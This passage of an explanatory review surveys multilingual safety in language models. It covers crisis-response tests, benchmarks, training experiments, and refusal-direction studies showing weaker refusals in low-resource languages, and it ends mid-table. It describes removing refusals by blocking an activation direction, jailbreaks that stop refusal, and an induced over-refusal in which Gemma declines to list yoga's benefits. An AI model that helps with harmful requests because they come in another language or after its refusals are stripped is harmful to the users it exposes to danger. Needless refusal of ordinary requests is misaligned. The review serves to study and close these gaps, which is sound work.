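Anthropic tests these subjects in two ways. In the single-message test, which combines all seven languages, the model answers one message that may indicate risk, and the answer counts as a success if it is harmless. In the conversation test, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The model being tested has to respond appropriately throughout the conversation.

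| Model | Single messages, API | Single messages, Claude.ai | Conversations, API | Conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The conversation test is harder and closer to how people in distress use a chatbot, but Anthropic doesn't state which languages it uses in it. The single-message scores are so high that they leave little room for a gap between languages. Neither test therefore shows whether Claude handles a long conversation about suicide as well in Hindi as in English.

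The conversation test would also need to be much larger to answer that question. If Anthropic measured two languages separately, each with a margin of error of ±14 points, the margin for the difference between them would be about ±20 points, so the test could miss a 15-point gap.

Anthropic's experts found subtle faults in Fable 5.1. The model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help, while still discouraging self-harm and directing the person to support. It had improved in other ways, such as asking more often whether the user was having suicidal thoughts. A simple harmless-or-harmful score would miss most of these behaviours, and judging them in Korean or Arabic takes a fluent speaker who also understands crisis care.

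Anthropic changed the Claude.ai system prompt to correct some of these faults. The same prompt directs people with signs of an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation that may not help users in other countries. Anthropic ran the tests without the finished product's extra safeguards, so the tests don't measure whether Claude.ai's crisis banner works equally well in every language.

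### Why outside tests find larger gaps

Both Anthropic and outside researchers have tested Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, 1.0% of its answers to harmful prompts in English were harmful, compared with 1.0% to 1.6% in the other six languages. In *TukaBench*, the rates were 13.9% in English and 32.6% in African languages.

Both rates are for English, so *TukaBench* must have harder prompts, stricter grading or both to account for the gap of almost 13 points. The gap is larger for Opus 4.5, which answered 99.5% of Anthropic's English prompts harmlessly but gave safe answers to only 37% of Said and Sani's. Said and Sani varied the framing of their prompts, whereas many of Anthropic's are straightforward violations. A model can recognise a blunt request for a weapon in seven languages and still behave differently across languages when a request takes more judgement.

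None of Anthropic's seven languages is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' cut-off. The set leaves out most of the languages in which other models did worst, including Bengali, Zulu, Somali and Latvian. It also leaves out some very large languages: Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's writing varies by language, but the published safety scores don't show how Claude's behaviour changes in the languages it writes less well.

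Claude's near-equal scores are still good evidence that it recognises plain harmful requests in all seven languages, including Hindi, where several older models did badly. Easy prompts don't guarantee similar scores across languages. On RefusEU, Llama 3.1 8B was almost perfectly safe in English but far less safe in Slovenian.

Anthropic's test set is private, so outsiders can't check the translations or whether the grading is equally strict in each language. Anthropic also uses these tests to find and correct problems during training. This helps people who write in the seven languages, but it makes the scores a less reliable guide to safety in other languages. If a new model became less safe in Hindi, Anthropic would probably notice before release, but the same tests would not reveal a similar decline in Bengali.

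## Training data and fine-tuning as causes

Safety tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and most are in English, so a model that writes good Slovenian may have been trained on few or no refusals in that language. Instruction tuning is mostly in English too, but the ability to follow instructions may carry over well enough for the model to answer questions in Slovenian. If refusing carries over less well than answering, the model will help with requests in Slovenian that it would decline in English.

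Shen and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 before and after safety tuning. Before tuning, 77% of its relevant answers to harmful prompts were harmful in five high-resource languages and 80% in five low-resource ones. In the chat version, which Meta had tuned, the rates were 36% and 57%. The gap grew from 3 points to 21 because tuning reduced harmful answers more in the high-resource languages.

### How much safety work covers other languages

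Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic body for language technology. They discarded the 28% that were not about language model safety and sorted the rest by language.

| Year | English only | Another language, or several | Share not limited to English |
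|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between the number of safety papers that study only English and the number that look beyond it. The difference grew from 5 papers to 83, but the share of papers that looked beyond English didn't fall, so the gap widened mostly because the field grew.

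English appears in roughly 190 of the papers and Chinese in about 20. Smaller languages usually appear only in tests of many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper that covers about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never mention which language they studied.

These are counts of papers, not training examples. The survey's evidence about developers is slightly more direct. Of 24 leading models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it, and the figures are from 2025.

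The public datasets are just as skewed towards English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. English is the only language in 113 of them and Chinese the only language in 10, while Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one dataset each. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language. One of these 16 covers 106 languages through automatic translation, while the remaining 143 datasets together cover 31.

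Only 6 of the 144 datasets contain good example conversations made specifically for training. Large companies have private data, so this shortage matters most to universities and small developers.

### The same training in ten languages

Shen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same number of examples in each of ten languages, which should fix the problem if a shortage of examples is the only cause. They machine-translated an English set of human preferences from Anthropic into Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu, and trained the model on all ten languages together. The table also includes Meta's chat version, but Meta hasn't published a breakdown by language of that version's training data.

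| Training | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Supervised, then preference | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Supervised tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and 10 in the low-resource ones. Adding preference tuning reversed much of this improvement. The likely cause is the reward model, which picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% in low-resource ones, when guessing would give 50%. A chatbot can learn little in a low-resource language such as Hausa from a reward model that does no better than chance.

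Training on one language at a time was no better. Examples in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and examples in a low-resource language helped in neither group.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, where the model saw too little of these languages to learn from examples in them. This is plausible for Kamba, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The translation program was probably worse in Kamba than in Spanish, so the Kamba examples may have been lower in quality, even though there were just as many of them.

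Their direct test of the idea is also weak. They repeated the supervised training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

The harmful rates also exclude irrelevant answers, which made up most of the answers in the low-resource languages. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of relevant answers gives a rough harmful rate for all prompts. In the low-resource languages, that rate was about 20% both before and after supervised tuning. For Meta's chat version, it was about 32% in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones, which reverses the gap seen among relevant answers alone.

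Meta's tuning raised the share of relevant answers by 58 percentage points in the high-resource languages but by only 12 in the low-resource ones. The model had barely learned to follow instructions in the low-resource languages, which fits the explanation that its safety behaviour was weaker there because its general ability was weak.

### English-only training against toxic text

Yet some safety training carries over very well to other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and harmless text and tested them in 17 languages. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO's penalty has the same form as the reward model's, −log σ(p − r), but p and r measure how much more likely the chatbot has become since training began to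 produce the preferred and the rejected text.

For the test, each model continued about 1,000 openings per language, 25 times each. These are the average chances that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic:

| Model | Before | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
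| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with higher rates than the two smaller ones, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of the larger models' parameters to save computing power. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent.

This doesn't contradict Shen's result, because the task and the languages differ. A model can become less toxic by making insults less likely whatever the prompt, but to refuse well, it has to recognise harmful requests and respond to them differently. Yong and colleagues list as an open question why training against toxicity carries over to other languages when refusal training doesn't.

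All 17 languages are also high- or medium-resource, and the training's success seems to depend on how well a model handles each language. Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model had too little pretraining text in them. They also found that the training carried over better to languages in which a model was good at matching sentences with their English translations.

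### English-only refusal training in newer models

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test for refusals. They took copies of Llama 3.1 from which other people had removed the refusals, and used DPO to teach them to refuse again with different mixtures of languages. These are the average unsafe-response rates on RefusEU:

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
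|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. English examples alone cut the larger model's average rate in these languages from 69% to 9%, so most of the effect carried over. But the rate was still 20% in Slovenian and 14% in Slovak. With examples in all twelve languages, those two rates were 1.5% and 0.7%.

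Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English isn't enough. This seems right for the larger model, although some of the improvement may come from the twelve-language mixture having twelve times as many examples. The smaller model, however, did better in the lower-resource languages when trained only in English than when trained on the full mixture.

After English-only training, the smaller model answered in the language of the question much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It may therefore have become safe in Slovenian partly by switching to English.

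The team also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Its unsafe-response rate in Latvian was 6% after training on English examples and 8% after training on Latvian ones, but the Latvian examples left its rate in English at 35%. Like Shen's single-language results, this suggests that a model learns refusal more easily in a language it knows well. However, both Llama models had been through Meta's safety training before someone removed their refusals, so the new examples may have revived old behaviour. A model that had never learned to refuse might need many more examples.

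*How I Aligned Your Model* also reports that small open models became safer after training on harmful and harmless prompts in many languages. The improvement was nearly as large in languages missing from the training set as in those included.

### Weak ability, or training that doesn't carry over

These experiments support two explanations. One is that the model knows the language too poorly to recognise a harmful request or to learn from safety examples. The other is that it understands the request, but its English safety training doesn't apply reliably in that language. They lead to different predictions:

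| Situation | If weak ability is the cause | If safety training doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent model in a well-resourced language with few safety examples | Little or no gap | A gap can remain |
| More pretraining text in the language | The gap narrows | The gap stays, or grows as harmful answers become more usable |
| More safety examples in the language | Little effect until the model knows the language better | The gap narrows |

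*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on AdvBench prompts in English and in Chinese translation. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the prompts in English and 12.5% in Chinese, while Gemma 2 9B gave them to 1.0% and 1.2%. Plenty of Chinese text exists for pretraining, so the difference between the models probably comes from how each developer trained its model. But if Meta used much less Chinese text than Google did, the cause could be Llama's weaker ability in Chinese.

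Krasnodębska's results make it possible to check ability more directly, because they include scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in several languages:

| Llama 3.1 model and language | General knowledge, correct answers | Unsafe answers on RefusEU |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, German | 54.1% | 0.7% |
| 8B, Czech | 50.9% | 13.0% |
| 8B, Polish | 50.2% | 2.3% |
| 8B, Lithuanian | 42.1% | 15.4% |
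| 70B, Lithuanian | 61.7% | 4.9% |

The small model scored about the same in Czech and Polish on the general knowledge test, yet it gave unsafe answers nearly six times as often in Czech. The large model scored higher in Lithuanian than the small one did in German, but was still less safe. Language ability therefore doesn't fully explain the differences in safety. However, RefusEU's prompts differ between languages, so harder Czech prompts could explain part of the Czech–Polish difference. A knowledge test also doesn't measure whether a model can detect a veiled threat.

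After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model had an unsafe-response rate of 20% in Slovenian, compared with 2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. This also suggests that weak ability is not the main cause, because the larger model should otherwise have done better.

Other evidence for poor carry-over is suggestive but more limited. Miao and colleagues give only one example of a model answering a general-knowledge question correctly and then complying with a harmful request in the same language. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) found that five of the cheaper commercial models could understand derogatory Bengali without handling it safely, but it tested only Bengali, and some of the grading was subjective. Two other studies examined models' internal activity. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models can recognise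 harm without refusing, and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only weak links between low-resource prompts and the model's English safety representations.

The comparison of Llama 2 and Vicuna in *All Languages Matter* gives the ability explanation less support than it first appears to. The paper reports that Llama 2 was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in other languages, and attributes this to Llama 2's stronger base model. But it has no Llama 2 results for Arabic or Bengali, where Vicuna did very badly. In the seven other non-English languages, both models averaged about 23% unsafe answers, and Llama 2 was safer only in Hindi and Japanese.

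Weak language ability is probably the main problem in languages such as Kamba, in which models can hardly follow instructions. Poor carry-over of safety training from English better explains the problem in languages such as Czech and Slovenian, which the larger models handle well. Neither explains why some models, such as the Grok models that Zhang and colleagues tested, do worst in English.

To separate the two causes properly, a developer would have to vary the amount of pretraining text and the number of safety examples independently. Outsiders usually can't separate them in commercial models because they don't know how much of each language went into pretraining or safety training. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* describes the two as distinct mechanisms that its data don't test, because the study neither measured nor changed the models' training.

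### Translated examples and too few native speakers

Developers who want safety examples in Hausa or Thai usually translate English ones, but translation can introduce errors and leave out local harms. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes an experiment in Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. It also describes a Singaporean guard model that did worse when its developers added directly translated training data.

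Even a perfect translation keeps the people, places and organisations of the English original. *How I Aligned Your Model* used its MSafeTemp dataset to compare prompts containing general terms with otherwise identical prompts that named local groups or institutions. Both versions got unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one version got one in both. A developer who trained only on translations could therefore miss many of the failures that occur with local names.

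Translated data can still improve safety. The MSafeTemp dataset consists largely of translated templates with the details filled in afterwards, and supervised training on it cut Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe-response rate from 15.9% to 1.7% across its multilingual test. The test prompts came from the same process, so the result probably overstates the improvement. After training, the model's score on a standard test of school mathematics fell from 84% to 68%.

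Native speakers could write better examples, but recruiting them for unpleasant work is slow and expensive. Chatbots are a poor substitute because many refuse to translate or write harmful prompts. Automatic checks can also fail. When safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample of MSafeTemp, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Training on prompts wrongly labelled "harmless" could teach a model to answer requests it should decline.

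Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, found a similar shortage in test data. Only 8 of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed were written entirely by native speakers. Low-resource languages were the main focus of 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks and 9 of the 10 general ability benchmarks. They chose the ability benchmarks partly as examples of good method, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, the ability benchmarks show that researchers with money and local partners can find native speakers of these languages. Mustafa and Wu treat the lack of annotators and research institutions as a separate problem from the lack of text.

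### Adding a language later

Local developers often train an existing open model further in their own language. This can weaken its safety even if all the new text is harmless. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that Upadhayay and Behzadan found such a decline when they trained safety-tuned models on new languages, including invented ones. The new training may interfere with what the model had learned about refusing.

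Yong and colleagues give Llama 3 as an example of how weakened safety behaviour can go unnoticed. Meta's report includes red-teaming results for eight languages, but other developers have adapted the model for other languages, such as Indonesian. Unless those developers run their own safety tests, nobody will know whether the adapted models still refuse harmful requests.

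## How refusal is represented across languages inside a model

When a model helps with a harmful request in Swahili, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model is weak in Swahili or its safety training doesn't carry over to the language. Researchers have looked at models' internal activity to find out.

### Finding the refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These lists are its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared them for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they recorded the activations for 128 instructions of each kind, all in English, and subtracted one average from the other:

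r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, r, is the refusal direction, a list of numbers that points from the typical harmless instruction towards the typical harmful one. Each layer gives a different r, so Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates and kept the one that best controlled whether the model refused.

The score of a new prompt x is how far it lies along r:

s(x) = h(x) · r / |r|

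Here h(x) is the prompt's activation, |r| is the length of r, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for harmful English prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0), and a harmful prompt in another language with the activation (1.5, 3) scores 1.5. Its second number is 3 rather than 1, perhaps because of the language, but this doesn't affect the score.

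The direction affects whether the models refuse. When the researchers added r to the activations for harmless instructions, the models started refusing them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers blocked the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful instructions.

### Two ways to miss the threshold

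Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 2. Harmful English prompts average 4 and harmless ones average 0, so the model handles both correctly. If the same harmful prompts average 1.5 in another language, most of them won't trigger the refusal mechanism, even though it works.

What a developer could do about this depends on the harmless prompts in that language:

| Prompts | Harmful, average score | Harmless, average score | Difference | Share of the English difference |
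|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Another language, scores shifted down | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 75% |
| Another language, scores overlapping | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 7.5% |

In the second row, the model still separates harmful from harmless prompts, and a threshold of 0 for that language would fix most of the problem. In the third row, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful prompts would also catch many harmless ones. Real models have no sharp threshold, and scores vary around these averages, so in both cases a model will refuse some prompts and answer others.

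### The same direction in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the XSafety team, tested whether the refusal direction is the same in other languages. They translated the English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate and called the result PolyRefuse. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B most closely.

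In the languages where a model already refused reliably, the refusal directions were nearly parallel. They were most similar around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. Blocking the direction from German, Chinese or Thai stopped nearly all refusals in every language where the model had been safe. With the English direction added, Gemma refused every harmful prompt in most languages, but it still failed to refuse 28% in Yoruba, down from 58%.

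If the direction is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rate to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt is to its own group and to the other group. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean clearer separation.

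| Language | Llama: not refused | Llama: separation | Qwen: not refused | Qwen: separation | Gemma: not refused | Gemma: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

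All three models separate the two kinds of prompt best in English, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba comes second, although it is by far the least safe language. Llama separates the prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it fails to refuse 83% of the harmful ones in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers point out that the Yoruba harmful prompts form a compact group, which raises the score. If so, the score is a poor measure of what goes wrong in Yoruba.

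Their other evidence for the explanation is better. The activations for harmful prompts that the models answered lay between those for refused prompts and those for harmless ones. When the researchers shifted these activations towards the refused group, the models refused 75% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model and language. This test covered six languages, but not Yoruba.

The finding that the directions are parallel is also limited to harmful prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse, because the researchers used only those prompts to calculate each language's direction. It shows that the model represents refusals similarly across languages when they happen, but it doesn't show the same for harmful prompts in general.

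### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

PolyRefuse's only clearly low-resource language is Yoruba, so its low-resource results could be specific to Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with three more languages on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, taking the refusal direction from layer 30.

| Language | Not refused | Separation | Not refused after adding the English direction |
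|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.36 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 | 43% |

Here the separation scores do follow safety, apart from the tiny difference between Bashkir and Tajik. The model behaved much the same in Belarusian as in English, perhaps because Belarusian is so close to Russian, although Ivanova didn't test that. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction roughly halved the share of prompts the model failed to refuse, so the mechanism is at least partly usable in those languages.

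At layer 30, the refusal directions for Bashkir and English had a cosine similarity of about −0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But similarity to the English direction peaked in layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and in layers 20 to 25 for Tajik, so a researcher who looked only at layer 30 could miss it.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That conclusion seems too strong for Tajik. Blocking the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful prompts the model didn't refuse from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. Blocking the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and a moderate one in Belarusian.

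She checked the machine translations herself, using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. "Not refused" also covers irrelevant and confused answers, so the 92% figure for Tajik doesn't mean that 92% of the answers were harmful.

### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues built LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Each harmful prompt has a literal translation that native speakers corrected and a localised version that they rewrote to sound natural in their community. If models failed only on the localised versions, cultural references would be the likely cause.

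The researchers measured the difference between harmful and harmless scores in each language as a share of the English difference, as in the last column of the invented example. All the results are from layer 16.

| Language | Mistral 7B: literal | Mistral 7B: localised | Llama 3.1 8B: literal | Llama 3.1 8B: localised | Qwen 2.5 7B: literal | Qwen 2.5 7B: localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
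| Amharic | 2.1% | 1.9% | −7.4% | −7.6% | −1.2% | 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −2.9% | −1.6% | −3.7% | 1.0% | −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | −7.7% | 27.3% | 27.7% | −1.1% | −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

A figure of 5% means that harmful and harmless prompts were a twentieth as far apart along the English direction as they were in English, not that the model refused 5% of prompts. The figure was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama in Swahili. The native speakers who read the answers also noticed that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

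Localising the prompts made a difference of at most about 3 points, which suggests that the main problem is the language and not the cultural content. However, some localised versions barely differ from the literal ones. In a Swahili question about opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changes.

The near-zero figures are less certain than they look because the harmless prompts came from different sources across languages. The English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi prompts from a collection of English–Twi translations, and those for the other three languages from Aya, a general multilingual dataset. Subtracting the harmless average is supposed to leave only the effect of harm, but here it also leaves any difference in subject and style between the collections, which could hide a real signal or create a false one.

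Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to begin a reply with a phrase from a list of standard refusals. The average probability was about 1% for both versions of the prompts. This measure misses refusals that are worded differently, and they give no English figure for comparison.

They argue that the models often understand a harmful request but don't connect it to the refusal mechanism. Their example is a Swahili answer in which Mistral agreed to find a buyer for stolen goods. But the paper's note beside that answer says Mistral had a limited understanding of the localised question and failed to understand the literal one.

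### Whether the findings conflict

The LoDNA team and Wang and colleagues mostly describe different kinds of language. The claim by Wang and colleagues covers languages in which a model already refuses reliably, and their results for Yoruba were weaker. Small open models do badly in all four LoDNA languages. Ivanova's results fall between the two, with Belarusian near one end and Bashkir and Tajik near the other. But Wang and colleagues also suggest that the shared direction doesn't depend on how much text is available in a language, and the later studies are evidence against that.

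*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* presents a more direct conflict. Aziz, Hanif and Koto extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 44% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Amharic.

The researchers calculated a single direction from all ten high-resource languages and scored the prompts in every language along it. They then measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were well above 0.5. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored lower than those in high-resource languages, which matches the "shifted down" case in the invented example. Adding the direction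 restored many refusals, but the low-resource languages needed more of it.

Both teams tested Llama and Qwen in Swahili and Amharic. A negative LoDNA figure, such as −7.4% for Llama in Amharic, means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The other team's measure would normally be below 0.5 on the same prompts, so the two results can't both be right about Amharic prompts in general.

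The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of harmless prompts, because Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. For Llama, the layer could also matter, because they used layer 10 and the LoDNA figures come from layer 16. For Qwen, they used layer 15, which is almost the same as the LoDNA layer. Rerunning the LoDNA prompts with matched harmless ones would be a simple way to test whether the harmless prompts explain the disagreement.

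The 23-language study is the more convincing of the two on this point, but its harmless prompts are everyday requests, so the score could partly reflect a prompt's subject rather than its harmfulness. A better test would include harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those researchers use to measure over-refusal.

It is also less clear that the models detect harm and then fail to act on it. The judge counted garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals. Qwen refused only 4% of harmful Amharic prompts, but native speakers in the LoDNA study found its Amharic badly corrupted. In some of the non-refusals, Qwen may have detected the harm but been unable to write a refusal in Amharic. This might also help explain why Qwen still failed to refuse about half of all the harmful Amharic prompts after a classifier had flagged them and the researchers had added the direction.

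### More than one direction

A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal, even in English. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals given because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear.

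*Minionese* describes two other studies that suggest a more complex account of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

A low score along the English refusal direction therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to detect the harm. For example, Swahili prompts given to Mistral had a negative score in the LoDNA results, but a classifier trained on Mistral's English activations still gave them a raised probability of being unsafe. The activations must have contained other signs of harm, or at least of something that usually goes with it.

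### Closed models, long conversations and crisis response

Researchers need access to a model's activations to measure any of this, so only the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do it for those models. The multilingual results above come mainly from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger commercial models have seen more text in most languages and have had different safety training, so their scores could shift less, or in other ways.

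Faruna reports a "Refusal Centroid Drift" of 0.55 in Igala for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model. Despite its name, the figure doesn't measure how the model represents refusal internally, because he calculated it from refusal rates and not from activations. It is the 90% refusal rate in English minus the 35% rate in Igala, whereas his own formula would give 1 − 35/90, or about 0.61.

All the multilingual experiments used single requests. In a long conversation, the activations at each reply also depend on all the earlier messages. A direction that works for a one-line request in German might be weaker after fifty friendly messages, but none of these studies tested that in any language.

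The evidence is least informative about crisis response. The experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that models may use the same direction when they refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts, but the direction doesn't show whether a model would ask about danger or name a working helpline.

In an example from LoDNA, Mistral was asked in English to prescribe antidepressants. It declined, expressed sympathy and encouraged the person to see a professional. When the request was in Amharic, it produced strings that a native speaker said were not real words.

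## Attempts to close the gap

The most obvious remedy is to train a model on safety examples in more languages. Developers can also add a guard model that covers those languages, translate messages into English before checking or answering them, or build crisis help into the product. Training has been tested in the most detail, but the tests mostly count unsafe answers to harmful requests, so they provide little information about conversations with people in distress.

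### Preference tuning in six languages

Aakanksha and colleagues took harmful prompts that native speakers had written for Cohere, 100 each in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Half concerned global harms and half local ones. A Cohere model rephrased them until there were about 5,500 prompts. Two models answered each prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The team mixed these examples with 30,000 ordinary ones and trained an early version of Aya 23 8B on them, first with supervised tuning and then with DPO.

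Harmful answers fell by 55% on English prompts translated into the other languages. On prompts written by native speakers, they fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi but only 32% in French, where harmful answers to the local prompts among them became more common. The model's general answers were better than the original model's 71% of the time, but it became worse at translation.

GPT-4 did most of the grading and was too lenient. On a sample of prompts, it marked 31% of the original model's answers and 14% of the trained model's as harmful. Native speakers marked 57% of the original model's answers as harmful and still marked 31% of the trained model's. By both counts, training roughly halved the share of harmful answers.

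Training only on local harms worked best, even against global ones. The model then gave harmful answers to 8% of the global prompts, compared with 12% after training only on global harms and 13% after training on both. This result is surprising and should be replicated before developers rely on it.

### Using English as the target

Native speakers can't write prompts for every language, so other researchers have tried to transfer the safety a model already has in English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start with a harmful prompt x, a safe reply s and an unsafe reply u, all in the same language. They calculate a "reward gap":

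RG = (1/|s|) log P(s | x) − (1/|u|) log P(u | x)

Here |s| and |u| are the reply lengths in tokens. Each half of the formula is an average log-probability per token, the same score Shah's team used to measure sycophancy. A larger gap means the model favours the safe reply more strongly. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 1.58 in English, 0.36 in Chinese and 0.05 in Swahili. It gave unsafe answers to 9%, 22% and 57% of the same 100 prompts, respectively.

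The training penalty for each prompt is

L = (β·RGₜ − RGₑ)² + |hₑ − h₀|²

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| RGₜ | The reward gap in the target language, such as Swahili, which training changes |
| RGₑ | The gap for the same prompt in English, from a frozen copy of the original model |
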